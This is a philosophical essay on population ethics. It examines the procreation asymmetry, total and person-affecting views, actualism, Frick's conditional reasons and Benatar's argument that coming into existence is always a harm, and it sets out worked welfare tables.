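# Is it a loss if happy future people are never created? The procreation asymmetry, Benatar's argument and person-affecting views

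## People who exist only if we create them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Most moral questions are about how to treat the people in a given population. But when a couple decides whether to have a child, or a government sets policies that will change the birth rate, some of the people with a stake in the choice will exist only under one of the options. Philosophers disagree about whether the happiness such a person would have had is any reason to create them, and whether it is a loss if they never exist.

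The disagreement is largest when the number of possible future people is largest. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2019) compares two long-term futures for humanity. The Good Future contains 10^20 (a hundred billion billion) flourishing human lives still to come, and the Extinct Future contains none. Thomas chose the figure for illustration, and some estimates are much larger. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars and could hold 10^23 biological humans at a time if ten billion lived around each star. If simulated minds count too, he estimated that about 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century that colonisation of the region is delayed.

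### The total view and its arithmetic

On the total view, which Thomas calls Totalism, we ought to make the expected sum of welfare as large as possible, whoever has it. "Welfare" here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and "expected" means that we weight the sum in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome. A straight choice between the Good Future and the Extinct Future is then no contest. The gambles are where the view becomes really demanding. Suppose that some act would replace a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future. The expected gain is

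10^20 × 10^−9 = 10^11 lives,

or a hundred billion. About eight billion people are alive today, so the gain is more than ten times the present population. Provided that a flourishing future life contains at least as much welfare as a present one, the total view would justify the act even if it destroyed all the wellbeing of everyone now living, and would still justify it if there were ten times as many of them. Bostrom draws a similar moral about timing. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so for a total utilitarian a cut of one percentage point in the risk of never colonising space is worth a delay of over ten million years.

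One could resist this conclusion by adding a constraint to the total view. Thomas mentions the rights of the present generation, which might forbid sacrificing it whatever the expected gain. But this doesn't change the sum, and a smaller sacrifice that violated nobody's rights would still be obligatory. The other way to resist is to question whether those 10^20 lives belong in the sum.

### From Narveson to McMahan

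The modern version of that doubt begins with Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He was answering the stock objection that utilitarians, who base morality on promoting happiness, must want us to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. Narveson thought this misread the theory. In his view, utilitarians want each person to be as happy as possible if that person exists, which implies nothing about how many people there should be.

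Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that something will soon make the Fervians much happier on the whole. He means that a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness rises, but no Fervian becomes happier, and the king's subjects would be right to feel cheated. A couple who have a very happy child raise the average in the same way. Narveson argues that being born doesn't make the child happier either, because the child has no earlier or alternative condition to compare its happiness with.

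He set aside what he called indirect effects. A new child may delight its grandparents or strain the food supply, and these effects on other people can create duties in the ordinary way. His claim concerned only the child's own happiness. The phrase "other things equal", which is very common in this literature, marks the same restriction.

Narveson came to the opposite conclusion about misery. He argued that we breach a duty to prevent suffering only if somebody suffers. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child breach it, because they could have prevented that child's suffering. But when a couple decline to have a happy child, no child exists who is less happy than they could have been. He extended this reasoning to whole populations, holding that a universe with people in it is not in itself morally better than an empty one, and that the size of population one prefers is a matter of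 taste.

In his 1973 article *Moral Problems of Population*, Jan Narveson put the idea in a now widely quoted slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome (2005) called the thought behind it "the intuition of neutrality" and described it as our most common intuition and one he shares.

Jeff McMahan introduced the name "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), a long review of a collection in which Narveson had revised his theory. It refers to the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all, while the fact that a person's life would be worth living provides no moral reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create that person. McMahan noted that Narveson accepts this view and that it fits common sense. It is now often called the procreation asymmetry.

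McMahan's hedge, "or only a relatively weak one", matters far more for 10^20 lives than for a single child. A reason a million times weaker than usual, added up over that many people, could still outweigh the interests of everyone alive. Later writers have mostly dropped the hedge. Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the strict form of the asymmetry, which holds that the fact that a life would be worth living is no moral reason at all to create it.

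### What we ought to do and what is better

Two different claims are called the asymmetry. One is about what we ought to do. Thomas formulates it for a choice between adding some new people and adding nobody, where neither option makes any difference to those who exist anyway. If the new people would certainly have bad lives, we ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, we may create them but need not. It follows that we would do nothing wrong in choosing the Extinct Future over the Good Future, at least as far as impartial beneficence goes. Thomas allows that the survival of humanity might also matter for some reason unconnected with welfare, but he doubts that such a reason would justify anything like the sacrifices that the total view does.

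The other claim, about value, is that adding miserable people makes the world worse but adding happy people does not make it better. Theron Pummer rejects this claim in *Adding Happy People*. He thinks we have about as much reason to settle other planets with trillions of happy people as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable lives.

A person can accept the claim about conduct and deny the one about value. Giving a kidney to a stranger makes the world better, but most of us think that nobody has to do it. Thomas takes seriously the possibility that population is similar. The value of an outcome may track total welfare, even if some of the considerations that make one outcome better than another never amount to a requirement to bring it about. On this view, the Extinct Future would be a staggering loss compared with the Good Future, but those who chose it would have done no wrong.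 So an argument that we have no duty to create happy people does not by itself establish that their absence is no loss. That conclusion needs the claim about value, which Narveson made in 1967.

### Welfare levels, dashes and contingent people

To make cases precise, philosophers assign each person a welfare level, a number for how well the whole life goes for the person who lives it. Above zero the life is good, and below zero it is bad. They then set out the options in a table. The simplest of Thomas's cases has three acts and two people:

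| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | — | −1 | 1 |

Each column is an option. The dash means that Eve never exists if we choose Act 1, whereas a zero would mean that she lives a life that is neither good nor bad for her. The difference doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, because neither a dash nor a zero adds anything to the sum. It is central to Narveson's view, because raising Eve from 0 to 1 would make her better off, while replacing the dash with a 1 would create her rather than make an existing person better off.

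If only Acts 1 and 2 are available, the asymmetry requires Act 1, because Act 2 adds a bad life and benefits nobody. If only Acts 1 and 3 are available, either is permissible. If only Acts 2 and 3 are available, Eve exists either way, so the asymmetry doesn't apply, and we should choose Act 3 because it is better for her.

Adam is a necessary person in all of these comparisons, meaning that he exists whichever option we choose. Eve is a contingent person when Act 1 is one of the two options, because she then exists under only one of them. In the choice between Act 2 and Act 3, she exists either way, so she is a necessary person. Whether someone is necessary or contingent therefore depends on which options we are comparing.

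Sometimes both options contain contingent people, in different numbers. If one policy would lead to seven births and another to ten births of entirely different children, the second has three excess people. Thomas stresses that this is a purely statistical notion, and no particular three of the ten children are the excess ones. In the choice between the Good Future and the Extinct Future, the number of excess people is the full 10^20.

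### Two uses of "person-affecting"

The widely used term "person-affecting" also comes from Narveson. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Derek Parfit reports Narveson's contrast between "impersonal" principles, such as that we ought to increase happiness, and "person-affecting" ones, such as that it is better to do what affects people for the better. Writers have since applied the term "person-affecting" to conflicting views.

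Elliott Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, defines a person-affecting view as one on which, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. The procreation asymmetry adds a duty not to create people with bad lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses "person-affecting perspective" more narrowly, to mean a concern with the interests of people who exist now. Below, "person-affecting view" has Thornley's sense, and "existing-people view" refers to Bostrom's perspective.

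The two views differ over bad lives. Suppose a decision today would cause a person to be born a century from now whose life is nothing but pain. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can object on that person's behalf, and anyone who accepts the whole asymmetry must. On the existing-people view, taken strictly, the misery has no weight because the victim is not alive now. The views also differ over necessary people, who are not yet born but will exist whatever we do. The existing-people view leaves them out too.

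This second gap nearly disappears in large-scale choices. Bostrom's 2003 version of the perspective officially included people who will come to exist, but he pointed out that almost any act with a significant effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore which people are born. Apart from existing embryos and fetuses, there would typically be no future person who exists whichever option we choose and whose welfare we could raise or lower. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives a broader definition that covers both uses. On this definition, the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on their "temporal or modal status", that is, when they exist or whether they exist regardless of the choice.

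### The three parts of a forgone future

Call the lives that would have been lived, had we taken an option that we did not take, a forgone future. One of the formulas in Thomas's paper adds up welfare separately for necessary people, for contingent people with good lives and for contingent people with bad lives, and the same division works for a forgone future. Here it is with invented numbers, for a future of 10^20 people of whom one in a hundred would have had a bad life:

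| Part | Who | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to people who exist anyway | 8 billion people, 10 units each | 8 × 10^10 |
| Good lives never lived | 99% of 10^20 people, at level 50 | 4.95 × 10^21 |
| Bad lives never lived | 1% of 10^20 people, at level −20 | −2 × 10^19 |

On the total view we add all three, and forgoing this future means losing about 4.93 × 10^21 units, nearly all of them from the good lives.

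Under the asymmetry, gains to people who will exist anyway count in favour of bringing the future about, and the bad lives we would create count against it. The good lives we would create give us no duty to bring it about, though defenders of the asymmetry disagree about whether they can make up for the bad ones.

On the existing-people view, only gains to people now alive matter, so the loss is 8 × 10^10 units. That is a tiny fraction of the total view's figure, but each of the eight billion people alive would still miss out on a large benefit.

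The philosopher David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm. He would still count the gains to people who exist anyway, but he would regard even a good life that is never lived as a harm avoided, because it would have contained some pain and nobody exists to be deprived of its pleasures.

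## A happy child and a miserable child

Suppose that a couple could have a child, and that the choice makes no difference to their own welfare or to anyone else's. In one version of the case the child would certainly be happy, and in the other it would certainly be miserable. Here are the options with invented welfare levels:

| | No child | Happy child | Miserable child |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple | 50 | 50 | 50 |
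| The child | — | 80 | −80 |

Under the asymmetry, the couple ought not to have the miserable child but are free to choose whether to have the happy one. Most people find the first claim obvious, and many find the second nearly as obvious. It is hard to explain how both can be true.

### Why the two verdicts are hard to combine

The natural explanation of each verdict conflicts with the other verdict. Jake Earl's *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2017) presents this as a dilemma about people we could create but haven't. If their welfare gives us moral reasons, the −80 is a reason not to have the miserable child, but the 80 is also a reason to have the happy one. If it doesn't, we have no reason to have the happy child, but also no reason to avoid having the miserable one. A total utilitarian finds a reason in both cases and someone who holds the existing-people view finds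 one in neither, so each can explain only one of the two verdicts.

We don't treat existing people in this lopsided way. Jonas Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, imagines somebody whose life will be neutral unless we intervene. Many of us think we have a reason not to make that life miserable and also a reason to make it happy, even if the reason against misery is stronger. In procreation, the reason against misery seems about as strong as before, while the reason for happiness disappears.

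One could accept both verdicts as basic, but Aaron asks for evidence that favours the asymmetry over a symmetrical theory and doesn't just repeat the intuition. I think that is a fair demand, because some philosophers don't have the intuition. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the asymmetry loses its appeal once we separate it from similar claims.

### Nobody is there to complain

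If the couple have the miserable child, somebody exists who can complain about it, but if they decline to have the happy child, nobody exists who could complain. Thornley finds something deeply appealing in this explanation of the asymmetry but thinks it is incomplete, because it doesn't settle cases in which we can create more than one person.

The idea goes back to Parfit. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, states the principle behind it: we have a moral reason to avoid complaints but no moral reason to promote gratitude. The two versions of the couple's choice have four possible results:

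| What the couple do | Complaint from the child | Gratitude from the child |
|---|---|---|
| Have the miserable child | Yes | No |
| Decline to have the miserable child | No | No |
| Have the happy child | No | Yes |
| Decline to have the happy child | No | No |

Only one row contains a complaint, so only one of these acts is wrong, and both verdicts follow.

The explanation depends on ignoring the last column. Anyone who thinks we have a reason to bring about lives for which people will be grateful will conclude that the couple have a reason to have the happy child. It doesn't help to point out that the grateful child doesn't exist when the couple decide, because the complaining child doesn't exist then either. If they rightly decline to have the miserable child, that child will never exist to complain. So we still need a reason to count merely possible complaints but not merely possible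 gratitude.

Complaints do have a special role in ordinary morality. If I break your leg, your complaint is evidence that I wronged you, whereas your gratitude for a present isn't evidence that I had to give it. Yet I could have had a reason to give the present even if I didn't have to. The complaint theory therefore explains why the couple may decline to have the happy child more convincingly than it explains why the child's happiness gives them no reason to have the child.

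### Only actual people count

Actualism is the view that only actual people matter morally, meaning everyone who has lived, is alive or will live. On its simplest version, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as that of any alternative. If the couple have the miserable child, the child is actual and would have been better off never existing, so they act wrongly. If they decline to have the happy child, they are the only actual people in the case, and they are at 50 either way, so they do nothing wrong.

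This reasoning assumes that never existing can be better for someone than a miserable life. According to a well-known objection, if never existing were better for the child than its life, that would still have been true if the child had never existed, yet nothing can be better or worse for someone who doesn't exist. Jack Spencer rejects the first step in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. He points out that an actual person can prefer a world in which they were never born, even though they would have no preferences in that world, and he thinks the same holds for their interests.

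The more serious trouble concerns the option that the couple don't take. Who is actual depends on what they do, and so what is permissible depends on it too:

| The choice | Permissible if they have the child | Permissible if they have no child |
|---|---|---|
| Happy child or no child | Only having the child | Either option |
| Miserable child or no child | Only having no child | Either option |

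The bottom right cell is hard to accept. Suppose a couple decline to create a child whose life would be terrible. Because the child never exists, its misery has no weight, so an actualist has to say that having the child would have been permissible. But if the couple had had the child, doing so would have been wrong. Spencer calls such an option "elusively permissible", because it is permissible only as long as nobody takes it. Philip Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, adds that the view defeats the purpose of deliberation, because the couple would have to predict what they were going to do before they could work out what reasons they had.

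Spencer also describes a choice between creating Misery, who would have a miserable life, and Moremisery, who would have an even worse one. If we create Misery, she is the actual one, so actualism implies that we ought to have created Moremisery, which seems clearly false.

In a 2007 paper, Caspar Hare proposed evaluating each act from the standpoint of the people who would exist if somebody performed it. On this view, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would be better for those people. Having the miserable child is then wrong whatever the couple actually do, and declining to have the happy child is always permissible. But in the choice between creating Misery and creating Moremisery, both acts are wrong, because whichever person we created, it would have been better for her if we had created the other.

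Daniel Cohen has also defended actualism against these objections. Li counts him and Spencer among the actualists who pair the view with a more sophisticated rule for working out what we ought to do from what is better.

Spencer's own theory is stable actualism. An option is stable if it is best, or joint best, both for the actual people and for the people who would exist if we chose it. Where there is a stable option, only stable options are permissible. Suppose the couple have declined to have the miserable child. Having the child would have been no worse for the actual people, but it would have been worse for the child, so that option isn't stable and was never permissible. If the couple in the happy case stay childless, both options are stable, so they have done nothing wrong.

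If the couple do have the happy child, Spencer thinks that declining would have been wrong, since the child now exists and is better off for it. He takes the asymmetry to mean that we can be obliged to create a happy person but never violate that obligation, because it arises only for those who fulfil it. He finds some support in how we look back on such choices, since parents can be glad that they created a happy person, while a couple who stayed childless have nothing to regret.

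Neither option is stable in the choice between creating Misery and creating Moremisery, so Spencer offers two ways to complete the theory. Under the first, both options are wrong. Under the second, we should minimise regret, which here means the amount by which our choice falls short of the best we could have done for the people who exist as a result. We should then create Misery.

These repairs deal with the two-option case, but Tim Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, argue that they break down when a third option appears. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. Having even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. She could take a cure first, at great cost to herself, and then her child, Pebbles, would be happy. The numbers in their calculation are these:

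| | Stay childless | Conceive without the cure | Take the cure and conceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilma | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Pebbles | — | −1 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only actual person, and conceiving without the cure would have been better for her, by 12 to 10. So staying childless is wrong on both simple actualism and Hare's view. Conceiving without the cure is also wrong, because it gives Wilma and Pebbles a total of 11 when the cure would have given them 12. Wilma can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having Pebbles, which leaves her 8 units worse off than if she had stayed childless. Both of Spencer's completions have the same result. A theory meant to explain why we needn't create happy people therefore requires Wilma to create one at a great sacrifice to herself, only because another option, which is also wrong, would have been better for her than staying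 childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek construct two further versions that permit Wilma to stay childless, but these also permit creating miserable people in cases where it seems wrong.

Li keeps the actualist ranking of outcomes but replaces the rule. He proposes that we have a reason not to do an act that would make things worse if we did it. On his view, we have no reason to do an act that would make things better if we did it, unless it is better as things actually stand. The couple then have a reason not to have the miserable child and no reason to have the happy one, whatever they go on to do.

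The rule looks like a restatement of the asymmetry, but Li tries to support it with examples from outside population ethics. Mary is considering whether to try a new drug that would leave her with an intense daily craving. She would have a reason not to try it if she couldn't afford a supply, but if her dealer offered her a free supply for life, being able to satisfy the craving would be no reason to acquire it. Li finds the same pattern in belief. Jane has a reason to avoid a book that would give her a false belief about how much a cloud weighs, but apparently no reason to buy a book just because it would give her a true one.

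This is the kind of evidence Aaron asked for, but it is open to an objection he had already made about a similar case. If I made you want me to scratch your nose and then scratched it, you would be no better off than if you had never had the itch. Mary's satisfied craving looks much the same, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it.

### Reasons that depend on existence

Frick traces the puzzle to the assumption that well-being is something to promote. He holds instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and he compares them with our reasons to keep promises. If I have promised to help you move house, I have a reason to help. If I know I would break the promise, I have a reason not to make it. But I have no reason to make promises just because I would keep them.

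A conditional reason can be understood in two ways, and Frick needs the less familiar one. On the more familiar reading, if we create a child, then we have a reason to make it happy. This implies nothing about whether to create the child. The reading also fails when a child would suffer incurable pain whatever we did. Many philosophers think that we cannot have a reason to do the impossible, so we would have no reason to make this child happy, and its suffering would give us no reason against creating it.

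Frick therefore says we have a reason to make this whole conditional true: "If we create a child, the child is happy." He treats it as what logicians call a material conditional, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. The middle column below shows when it is true. The last column is for a sentence that Aaron uses against him.

| Outcome | "If we create a child, the child is happy" | "If we create a child, the child is not happy" |
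|---|---|---|
| No child | True | True |
| Happy child | True | False |
| Miserable child | False | True |

If any child the couple had would be miserable, having one would make Frick's sentence false, and they could keep it true only by not having a child. So they have a reason not to have one. This is an ordinary reason that applies to them now, even though we derived it from a conditional one. If any child they had would be happy, the sentence is true whether or not they have one, so it gives them no reason either way.

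Frick derives a reason not to create the miserable child, but for the happy child he shows only that his conditional principle gives no reason to create it, and some other principle might still give one. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider his account more plausible than earlier ones. But they conclude that his principle, even with the two rules of inference he adds, explains the asymmetry only if he relies on a further asymmetry, which he leaves unexplained and which in effect restates the original.

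Aaron offers a rival principle of this kind. Suppose we have a reason to make the sentence in the last column false. The only way to do that is to create a happy child. This reason is conditional in the same way as Frick's, and together the two principles give us a reason to create happy people and a reason not to create miserable ones. Frick therefore has to explain why we should accept his principle and reject the rival.

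His analogy with promises might do that, but Aaron thinks the analogy fails when we consider value. Suppose you are going to bring your friend some cookies, and you could either promise to do so beforehand or just turn up with them. In many circumstances the promise adds nothing good, while breaking it would add something bad. Someone who wanted only to promote good and prevent bad would therefore already treat promises asymmetrically. Extending this to children requires assuming that a happy life adds nothing good, which is the point in dispute.

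Frick also appeals to justice. We ought to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create new people only so that they could treat one another justly. Aaron replies that this depends on what justice is. If it matters only because it makes people's lives better, the example repeats the claim about happy lives. If injustice is bad but just treatment is merely neutral, justice resembles promising, and the comparison with happiness fails as before.

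Frick's remaining argument is that reasons of beneficence are reasons to act for people's sake, and that we can't create a happy person for her own sake because she isn't there to benefit. But the miserable person doesn't exist either when we decide not to create her. Frick answers that we can have a reason now against bringing about a world in which she suffers, since she exists in that world. The happy person also exists in the world where she flourishes, so if a possible person's suffering can count against a world, her flourishing should be able to count in its favour.

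Chappell has made the same objection. He thinks Frick conflates two features that a reason might have. A reason can be directed at an individual, meaning that each person's well-being matters for that person's sake and people are not interchangeable containers of welfare. It can also be conditional on existence, meaning that it never favours creating anyone. Frick is right that we shouldn't treat people as containers, but this supports only reasons directed at individuals, and those could include a reason to create somebody for the sake of the good life she would have. Chappell also objects to the comparison with promises. The best we can do with a promise is to avoid breaking it, so if people were like promises in this respect, the best we could do with a life would be to keep it from going badly.

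In his defence, Frick never claimed to have a decisive argument against symmetrical theories, and he doubts that he needs one. He begins from the intuitive appeal of the asymmetry and tries to remove the obstacles to accepting it. He also quotes Broome's observation about road safety. The people saved by safer roads go on to have children and grandchildren, whose total well-being will usually be far greater than their own, yet we routinely ignore it when we decide how much to spend. This is some evidence that many of us do not count future happiness in the way symmetrical theories require, though it could also be an oversight.

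### A theory with no reasons to promote the good

A year after criticising Frick, Aaron offered his own explanation, the Less Bad Theory. He holds that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but no moral reasons to promote what is good for them, whether or not they already exist. The theory gives both verdicts directly and avoids the awkward claim that happiness matters for existing people but not when we ask whether to create someone.

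One objection is that we have reasons to make existing people happier. Aaron accounts for these reasons by counting unfulfilled potential as bad. If an accident leaves someone with the mental life of a contented dog, they have suffered a great misfortune that the dog has not, even if they never feel it, because human lives can be so much better than that. When we help people, we bring their lives closer to how good a human life could be. He suggests that every life still falls short to some degree, although missing out on a million happy years is a very slight misfortune because hardly anyone could have had them.

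So the couple who decline to have the happy child leave nobody's potential unfulfilled. On this theory there is also no moral reason to create a flourishing human rather than a flourishing cat. Aaron welcomes this implication, but others may find it hard to believe.

The Less Bad Theory is more unified than the claim it explains, but I don't think it meets the demand he put to Frick. Someone who believes happiness is worth promoting will see no reason to redescribe every benefit as the removal of a misfortune, unless they already want to avoid concluding that we have a reason to create happy people.

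### The button and the apple

Chappell himself thinks that we do have a reason to create happy people, and that we overlook it because having children is so demanding. He estimates that pregnancy alone is more demanding than donating a kidney, even before counting the work of raising the child. By contrast, people can normally avoid having a miserable child without giving up anything they want. Our intuitions would therefore look asymmetrical even if we had reasons both to create happy children and to avoid creating miserable ones.

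To remove the burden, Chappell imagines that a colony of happy people will come into existence in an inaccessible realm unless you eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a reason not to eat it, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

Spencer also removes the burden but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his version, we can create a happy person, Joy, by pressing a button, and she will never interact with any of us. He still thinks it is permissible not to press it. The two cases differ in ways that may affect our reactions. Chappell's involves a whole colony, and eating the apple would prevent people from existing, while Spencer's involves one person, whom we would have to act to create. Chappell chose a case of prevention because we can avoid creating a miserable child just by refraining from something, and he wanted a case where we could also let happy people come into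 existence just by refraining.

Having the happy child would also be no burden to the couple at the start of this section, so the demandingness of a duty to have children cannot justify the verdict that they may decline. At most it explains why we find the verdict so natural. People seem to differ in whether they still have the intuition when they really imagine that the choice involves no burden, and their answer may also depend on how many people would be created.

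### A weaker reason to create happy people

Many of the asymmetry's critics accept a weak asymmetry, which is close to McMahan's hedged form. It holds that we have some moral reason to create happy people but a stronger reason not to create miserable ones. In a version Frick describes, the reason to create happy people is also much weaker than our reason to give the same benefits to people who already exist.

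One argument for such a view is that our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them, as Elizabeth Harman has argued. This would apply to people we create as well. Chappell suggests a different argument, which starts from a case of Melinda Roberts's. We can either greatly improve the life of Ann, whose welfare is close to zero, or create Ben, whose welfare would equal Ann's gain. Most people would help Ann. Chappell thinks this may be because she is badly off. But if we would still favour her if she were already doing well, we may be partial to people who exist, or will exist, regardless of what we choose. He describes this as a modest partiality in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), a response to Spencer.

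Partiality towards actual people could go wrong with a miserable child. We might discount the child's interest in not existing, allow the child to be created, and then have to give its misery full weight because the child is now actual. Chappell proposes that we should not act in ways we can predict we will regret. Under this rule, we may discount a possible person's interest in coming to exist but not their interest in avoiding a miserable life, which results in the weak asymmetry.

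The weak asymmetry needs much less explaining than the strict one, because happiness and misery both count. But Earl points out that even a weak reason can create an obligation when nothing opposes it, so our couple would act wrongly if they declined to have the happy child. If a new life were happy enough, we might also have to create it instead of preventing an existing person's suffering.

Aaron raises a different problem. If the good in a new life added very little to our reasons for creating it, while the bad counted in full against creating it, we would have a reason not to create excellent lives that contained a modest amount of pain. To avoid this, defenders of the weak asymmetry have to say that happiness does more to justify creating a life than to require it. A simple weak reason seemed to avoid complications such as this distinction between justifying and requiring reasons.

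How weak would the reason have to be before Thomas's Good Future, with its 10^20 lives, stopped outweighing the interests of everyone alive? Suppose that the welfare of a new happy person has only a fraction of the weight of an existing person's, and that each future life contains as much welfare as each of the eight billion present ones:

| Weight of a new happy life | 10^20 such lives count for as much as | Multiple of the present population |
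|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10^17 existing lives | 12.5 million |
| One millionth | 10^14 existing lives | 12,500 |
| One billionth | 10^11 existing lives | 12.5 |

The discount makes a large difference to gambles. With a weight of one millionth, a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future counts for 100,000 lives, compared with 100 billion on the total view. But when the outcomes are certain, the forgone future outweighs the present population at every weight in the table. The weight would have to be about one in 12.5 billion for the 10^20 lives to count only as much as the present population. At that weight, a new life of eighty happy years would count for as much as a fifth of a second of happiness for someone who already exists. Anyone who accepts Chappell's verdict about the apple presumably thinks the reason is much stronger than that. A defender of the weak asymmetry could deny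 that such small reasons add up across people, but that is a further claim about aggregation, which the weak asymmetry does not support.

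## A good life that contains some pain

The happy child in the couple's choice had a welfare level of 80, but a life with a high total can still contain pain, as every actual life does. Suppose Ruth is happy for ninety years and the only bad thing that happens to her is one pin-prick. Was it better for her that her parents created her?

If a couple has a daughter whose life is good but contains some pain, they did something very good on the total view. Most defenders of the procreation asymmetry would say that they were free to have her or not. David Benatar thinks they harmed her. His critic H. Skott Brill finds it remarkable that Benatar's argument seems to make coming into existence a net harm even for someone whose only misfortune is a pin-prick.

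### Benatar's table

Benatar first set out the argument in a 1997 article and developed it in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates it in reply to critics. Here are its four claims, applied to Ruth:

| | Ruth exists | Ruth never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody is there to miss it |

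"Pain" and "pleasure" stand for harms and benefits of every kind. The two evaluations on the right are comparisons with the cells on the left. Benatar accepts that the absence of pain has no value in itself when nobody exists. He calls it good because it is better than the pain Ruth would otherwise have felt. He calls the absence of her pleasure "not bad" because he thinks it is no worse than her having it.

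Benatar concludes that it would have been better for Ruth never to exist, because never existing is better than existing as far as pain goes and no worse as far as pleasure goes, and an option that is better in one respect and worse in none is better overall. This reasoning doesn't depend on the amounts of pain and pleasure. David Boonin, another critic, imagines a Lucky Child who will have a million units of pleasure and only 100 units of pain, and Benatar replies that this child isn't lucky enough if its parents actually create it.

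Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, explains that a zero in the bottom right cell would misrepresent Benatar's view, because it would give existing an advantage of a million units, which he denies. Benatar uses "not bad" to mean "not worse". An hour of dreamless sleep is not bad, yet it is worse than an hour of bliss, and if he meant "not bad" in that sense, his argument would fail at once. So he needs a reason to think that the absence of a million units of pleasure is no worse than their presence.

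### Sick and Healthy

Benatar illustrates the claim with two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill, though he lacks Sick's capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick but gives him no advantage over Healthy, for whom its absence is not bad. Benatar thinks the pleasures of existing people are likewise good for those who have them but no advantage over never existing.

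Brill objects that quick recovery is good only for what it leads to, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar replies that any comparison between two existing people has to use a good that one of them can lack without missing out, because an existing person who lacks something good in itself always misses out. He adds that his comparison only illustrates a claim he has defended on other grounds.

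He also says that calling pleasure good in itself could mean either that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He argues against the second idea by imagining shmersons, creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. Shmersons don't exist, and he finds it bizarre to think that the world is worse for lacking their pleasure.

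The example of the shmersons is more persuasive than that of Sick and Healthy. Healthy doesn't need the capacity to recover quickly because he already has the health that recovery would give him. Someone who never exists doesn't get the joys of life in some other way. If Healthy lacked both health and the capacity to recover quickly, we would say that Sick had an advantage over him.

### For whom is the absence of pain good?

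If Ruth never exists, there is nobody whose pain is absent. In *Critical Study*, her review of Benatar's book, Harman (2009) argues that he moves between two kinds of goodness. Plausibly, the absence of suffering is impersonally good, that is, good for the world. But to show that creating Ruth harms her, Benatar needs the absence to be better for Ruth. If he relied on impersonal goodness, he would also have to weigh the good things in her life against the bad, which his argument is meant to make unnecessary.

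Benatar replies, in a passage Piller quotes, that he never meant impersonal goodness. We can compare a world where Ruth exists with one where she doesn't, and judge both by the interests she has in the first. By that standard, a world without her pin-prick is better in one respect.

This explains the top right cell but makes the one below it harder to defend. Ruth also has an interest in her ninety happy years, so by the same standard a world without them seems worse. Harman likewise argues that if the absence of suffering is good for the person we didn't create because the suffering would have been bad for her, then the absence of pleasure should be bad for her because the pleasure would have been good for her.

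Benatar's *Still Better Never to Have Been* (2012) answers Harman and several other critics. In the passage Piller quotes, Benatar concedes that we could consistently call the absent pleasures bad. He thinks we shouldn't, because we would then have to give up several other judgements that nearly all of us make.

Piller has a more exact diagnosis. He thinks each of Benatar's claims is true on some reading, but that the readings don't fit together. We can judge Ruth's existence by the interests she has if she exists, or we can judge it on the assumption that she never exists, in which case nothing is better or worse for her:

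| Standard | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's interests, if she exists | Existing is worse for her | Existing is better for her |
| No interests, if she never exists | Existing is not worse for her | Existing is not better for her |

Benatar's argument takes the pain cell from the top row and the pleasure cell from the bottom row. If we could mix rows, we could just as well take pleasure from the top and pain from the bottom. Existing would then be better in one respect and worse in none, so any life with something good in it would be a benefit, even decades of torture with one pleasant afternoon. Piller rejects both arguments and says we have to stay in one row. There is nothing to compare in the bottom row, so we have to use the top row and weigh Ruth's happiness against the pin-prick. Her life was much better for her than never existing.

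Benatar can reply that the mirror-image argument conflicts with what we believe about misery, while the values in his own table fit our other judgements. His case therefore depends on those judgements and on whether we need the table to explain them.

### Four judgements the table is meant to explain

Besides the procreation asymmetry itself, Benatar lists three similar judgements that he thinks most people accept:

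| | About misery | About happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | We have a duty not to create miserable people | We have no duty to create happy people |
| Reasons beforehand | A child's future suffering is a natural reason not to have it | It is strange to have a child in order to benefit that child |
| Regret afterwards | We can regret, for a child's sake, having created it to suffer | We cannot regret, for a child's sake, never having created it |
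| Distant places | We are rightly sad for strangers who suffer far away | We need not mourn the happy people missing from an empty planet |

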